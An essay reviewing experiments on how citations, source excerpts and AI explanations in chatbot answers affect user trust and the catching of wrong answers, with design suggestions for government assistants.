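In March 2024, Ding and colleagues had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and the participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Software found the citations by searching Google for pages relevant to the finished answer, so ChatGPT had not used them to write it. Some participants instead got web addresses drawn at random from searches for other people's questions.

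Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be chance. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, and only 0.13 points higher than with no citations. That last difference could easily be chance in a study of this size, although the paper's summary says that even random citations increased trust.

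The gap between relevant and random citations is also hard to explain. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it. They did that for 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.77%). On the others, relevant and random citations looked the same. When people checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, which is too high to explain more than a small part of the gap. The rest may reflect chance differences between the people in the two groups. The analysis also appears to treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, which makes all the results look more certain than they are. The best-supported finding is that a bracketed number raises trust a little, mostly among people who never look at the address.

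Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. The paper's summary describes this as a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", but the finding is only a correlation. Participants may have checked because they already had doubts, as the idea taken from Baier predicts. An odd-looking address may have lowered their trust, or careful people may give lower ratings in general. An experiment that automatically showed the address to a random half of participants would help separate these explanations. People who checked a random citation showed no significant loss of trust in later answers, so a bad link may do little to reduce later trust in an assistant, even when someone notices it.

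Li and Aral (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, committing to a study plan in advance, and found that even wrong or invented links raised trust. This is more worrying than a small rise in trust from links to genuine pages, because readers can't use an invented link to check the answer.

Citations may stop affecting trust once people learn whether an answer was correct. In the largest of these experiments, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about gardening, maths or medicine. Some saw source icons or a confidence rating with the answer. These had a small effect on first impressions, but the effect disappeared when participants learned whether the answer was correct. Participants were sceptical of the medical answers with or without these additions. Outside the experiment, though,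 people who ask about a benefit or a tax rule usually aren't told whether the answer was right, so they have to act on their first impression.

### When sources expose a wrong answer

Kim and colleagues (2025) had people answer factual questions with an AI's help and found a more hopeful result. According to Blanchard and colleagues' review, sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues add that the sources made participants more confident and seemed to make the AI more credible. Participants who verified the sources were better at judging when to rely on the AI, though some still accepted wrong answers.

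These findings are compatible with the experiments on trust. Ding and colleagues averaged ratings over all answers, most of which may have been right, whereas Kim and colleagues looked separately at wrong ones. People who must answer a question correctly also have more reason to open a source than people who only rate an answer. And a genuine page can reveal a mistake in the answer, which a random one usually can't.

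A simple calculation shows how the same link can help some people and mislead others:

share who accept a wrong answer = c × m + (1 − c) × (a + g)

Here c is the share of people who check the source, and m is the share of those checkers who still accept the wrong answer. The share who would accept it without a link is a, and g is how much a link raises that share among people who don't check. Suppose a is 70%, g is 4 percentage points and m is 25%. Adding a link then lowers acceptance from 70% to 64% if 20% of people check, but raises it to 73% if only 2% check. With these invented figures, the link helps only if more than about 8% of people check. If the source page is confusing and 60% of checkers still accept the answer, that threshold rises to about 29%.

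The material people see when they check an answer also matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 AI-generated answers about three science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another got the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's words, and a third got an AI's explanation of why the answer was right. The researchers excluded people who mostly didn't open this material, so the results concern those who opened it.

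| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows follow from the published averages if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in each group:

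wrong answers accepted = (share accepted − share judged correctly + 0.3) / 0.6

People who read the AI's explanation accepted about three times as many wrong answers as those who read the paragraphs. They also gave the AI that wrote the answers a higher trust rating, 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.3. But the groups judged nearly the same share of answers correctly overall, because most answers were right and people who read the explanation were also more likely to accept those. A department that measured only overall accuracy or trust could therefore choose the display that is worst for catching mistakes.

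The researchers had instructed the explaining model to justify each answer, though its output sometimes included objections to a wrong one. A model instructed to give arguments for and against each answer might do less harm.

The paragraphs also make people reject more right answers. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and people judge them as they did in this experiment. With the paragraphs, they would accept 19 of the wrong answers instead of 60, but reject about 140 of the right ones instead of about 20. The paragraphs are still the better choice if rejecting a right answer leads only to an unnecessary phone call and accepting a wrong one can mean losing a benefit.

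### How often people check

Most AI users say they check AI's answers at least some of the time. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, and 14 said they always did. The majority fell in between, but that group could include people who check only one answer in 50.

When researchers observe what people do, they find much less checking. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students used nine chatbots and judged the accuracy of the answers. They hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students still rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5. The sample was very small, the systems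 date from July 2025, and a question about why leaves change colour gives people little reason to check. Someone with a benefit at stake might check more carefully.

People spend little time reading sources even when a task requires them to cite some. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote short policy essays with an AI's help and had to cite at least four sources. They spent an average of 23 to 69 seconds reading sources over the whole session, depending on how the screen displayed them. They mostly hovered to see a preview.

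People can also check answers without clicking citations. They can search elsewhere, which was the most common method in the survey, or question the assistant directly. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 user replies to chatbot answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. That is more checking than the click rates would suggest, but many of these users were asking the assistant to check an answer it may have got wrong itself.

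Users often had little else to rely on. In the same conversations, 31.9% of answers appeared to invoke research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because only about two-thirds of the phrases the software flagged were confirmed in a small manual check. The saved records may also have lost some links, which would make the second figure too low. Even so, the assistants referred to authorities far more often than they gave a link that users could check.

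Researchers don't know whether people check a government assistant's answers more or less than they check ChatGPT's. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of advisers backed by an organisation, and note that a branded interface could make it harder for users to judge when to rely on the adviser. An official name may reduce checking where mistakes do the most harm, since some participants in early research on GOV.UK Chat assumed it couldn't be wrong.

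### Can a few checkers protect everyone else?

Citations can benefit even readers who never open them. If a journalist, a welfare adviser or a persistent user checks a citation, finds a mistake and reports it, the operator can correct it for everyone.

Suppose 1,000 people get the same wrong answer with the same link, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of noticing the mistake and reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

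1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 5,000 people, it is more than 99%. A specialist who tests the assistant on purpose would probably find the mistake much sooner.

A reader who reports a mistake protects others only if the mistake repeats. Everyone who visits a web page sees the same text, but an assistant writes a new answer each time. A mistake in an official page will reach many people, and so will one caused by a search that keeps missing the same exception. If the model misreads a page once, the mistake may reach only one person, and nobody else will have a chance to catch it. Reporting a recurring mistake also doesn't help people who have already acted on it, unless the operator can contact them.

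*Checkers need to see what other people see.* Biswas and Lin found that questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned or disputed at least 71% of the answers. This is consistent with a few people doing much of the checking, although the data don't show which conversations came from the same person. But an objection in a private chat corrects only that chat, at best, so the user has to send the answer and its sources to someone who can fix the problem. Warren and colleagues' survey is mildly encouraging, because 52.2% said one reason they check is to make sure information is accurate before they share it.

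*The links have to stay the same.* An adviser who opens a client's link a month later may find that the page has been edited. If she asks the question again, she may get different sources, as often happened when Jiang and colleagues tested ChatGPT. Saving the answer with a link to a dated copy of the page would solve both problems.

*The links have to be accurate.* When a cited page doesn't support the claim, the checker can't easily tell whether the claim is false or the assistant cited the wrong page. If that happens often, as it did in the tests of research agents, even a diligent checker will waste much of her time.

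Somebody also has to act on a mistake once it is found. Reporters exposed the illegal advice given by New York's MyCity chatbot in 2024, but the city kept it running until early 2026. Those reporters, like the tax specialists who tested GOV.UK Chat, had set out to look for errors and weren't ordinary users who happened to click on a link.

The opposing view is that citations mainly give an assistant credibility it hasn't earned. Readers trust an answer more when they see a link, few of them open it, and the company benefits whether or not the page supports the answer. Li and Aral's experiment is strong evidence for this view. If people who notice a bad link keep trusting the assistant, as Ding and colleagues' data suggest, the company also has little reason to improve its links.

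Removing the links would leave readers with an equally fluent answer and take away the checkers' best evidence, so it wouldn't solve the problem. Whether links do more to help checkers or to give answers unearned credibility depends on the assistant. If a government assistant draws on a fixed collection of official pages, advisers can fairly easily find recurring mistakes and report them to a department. Such mistakes are much harder for outsiders to find in a chatbot that searches the open web and cites different pages each time, so the credibility of its links is more likely to be unearned. Its operator could earn some of that credibility by having people regularly check a sample of citations and publishing the results.

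### Displaying sources so that people can check them

The experiments suggest it is better to show the relevant passage than only a link. Irons and colleagues' participants judged answers about as accurately when shown three paragraphs as when shown the whole article, and took less time. Warren and colleagues' interviewees also preferred excerpts attached to particular claims. One said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". An excerpt at least shows what the research found. Warren and colleagues interviewed only eight people, all in their teens or twenties, so these preferences may not be typical.

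However, a short excerpt can leave out an exception. When an answer summarised several facts, people in Irons and colleagues' experiment did somewhat better with the whole article than with the paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. An assistant should therefore show enough surrounding text to include any conditions and link to the exact place on the full page. Software should copy the passage from the stored document, because an AI's explanation of why the page supports the answer could have the same effect as the explanations in the experiment.

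*Marked gaps* show which parts of an answer have no source. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed online workers pairs of answers to the same question, one of them deliberately made worse. The workers said which they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with accurate notes attached. Some notes listed or linked the supporting passages, some marked an answer as having "no traceable origin", and others listed topics an answer had left out. The workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them.

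That is a large improvement, although the better answer still lost or tied in 45% of comparisons. Only 21 people took part, and seeing the same pair twice may have shown them what the researchers hoped to find. The workers also tended to dismiss sources when a question was a matter of opinion.

The researchers knew which answers had no source because they had created them without one. A real assistant can't reliably tell when it has answered from memory, but it can check whether any retrieved passage supports a claim. For the house given to a sister, a truthful display could read: "GOV.UK says that you don't usually pay tax on gifts to a husband, wife, civil partner or charity. The passages we found don't say what happens if you give a property to your sister." That would have given the user a reason to look further or phone someone.

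A specific note like this is likely to work better than a general warning. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no significant effect on how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another study, people caught more errors when they read a description of where the AI tended to fail. If an assistant often misses exceptions for families, a note about that could appear beside its answers about families.

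None of these experiments tested the effect of showing dates. A label such as "updated last week" could mislead readers if an editor only corrected a spelling mistake. The date the rule took effect and the date of the copy the assistant used would be more useful. Researchers could test whether dates help by showing people an outdated answer, with or without dates, and counting how many notice that it is outdated.

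The best layout depends on the number of sources. He and Liu compared a list that users had to open, cards that appeared when they hovered over a citation, a list under the answer and a sidebar that lined up each source with the text. None had a significant effect on trust. The sidebar was associated with better-argued essays when the AI gave many citations and worse-argued ones when it gave few, as scored by a language model. The effect changed direction at roughly 20 citations over a conversation of four or five answers, according to the published estimates. An assistant that usually cites two or three pages would probably do better to put each passage directly under the sentence it supports.

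Before choosing a display, a department could test it on members of the public using a mix of right and deliberately wrong answers. It should count how many wrong answers people accept and how many right ones they reject, and record whether they open the source. A trust rating wouldn't measure any of these.
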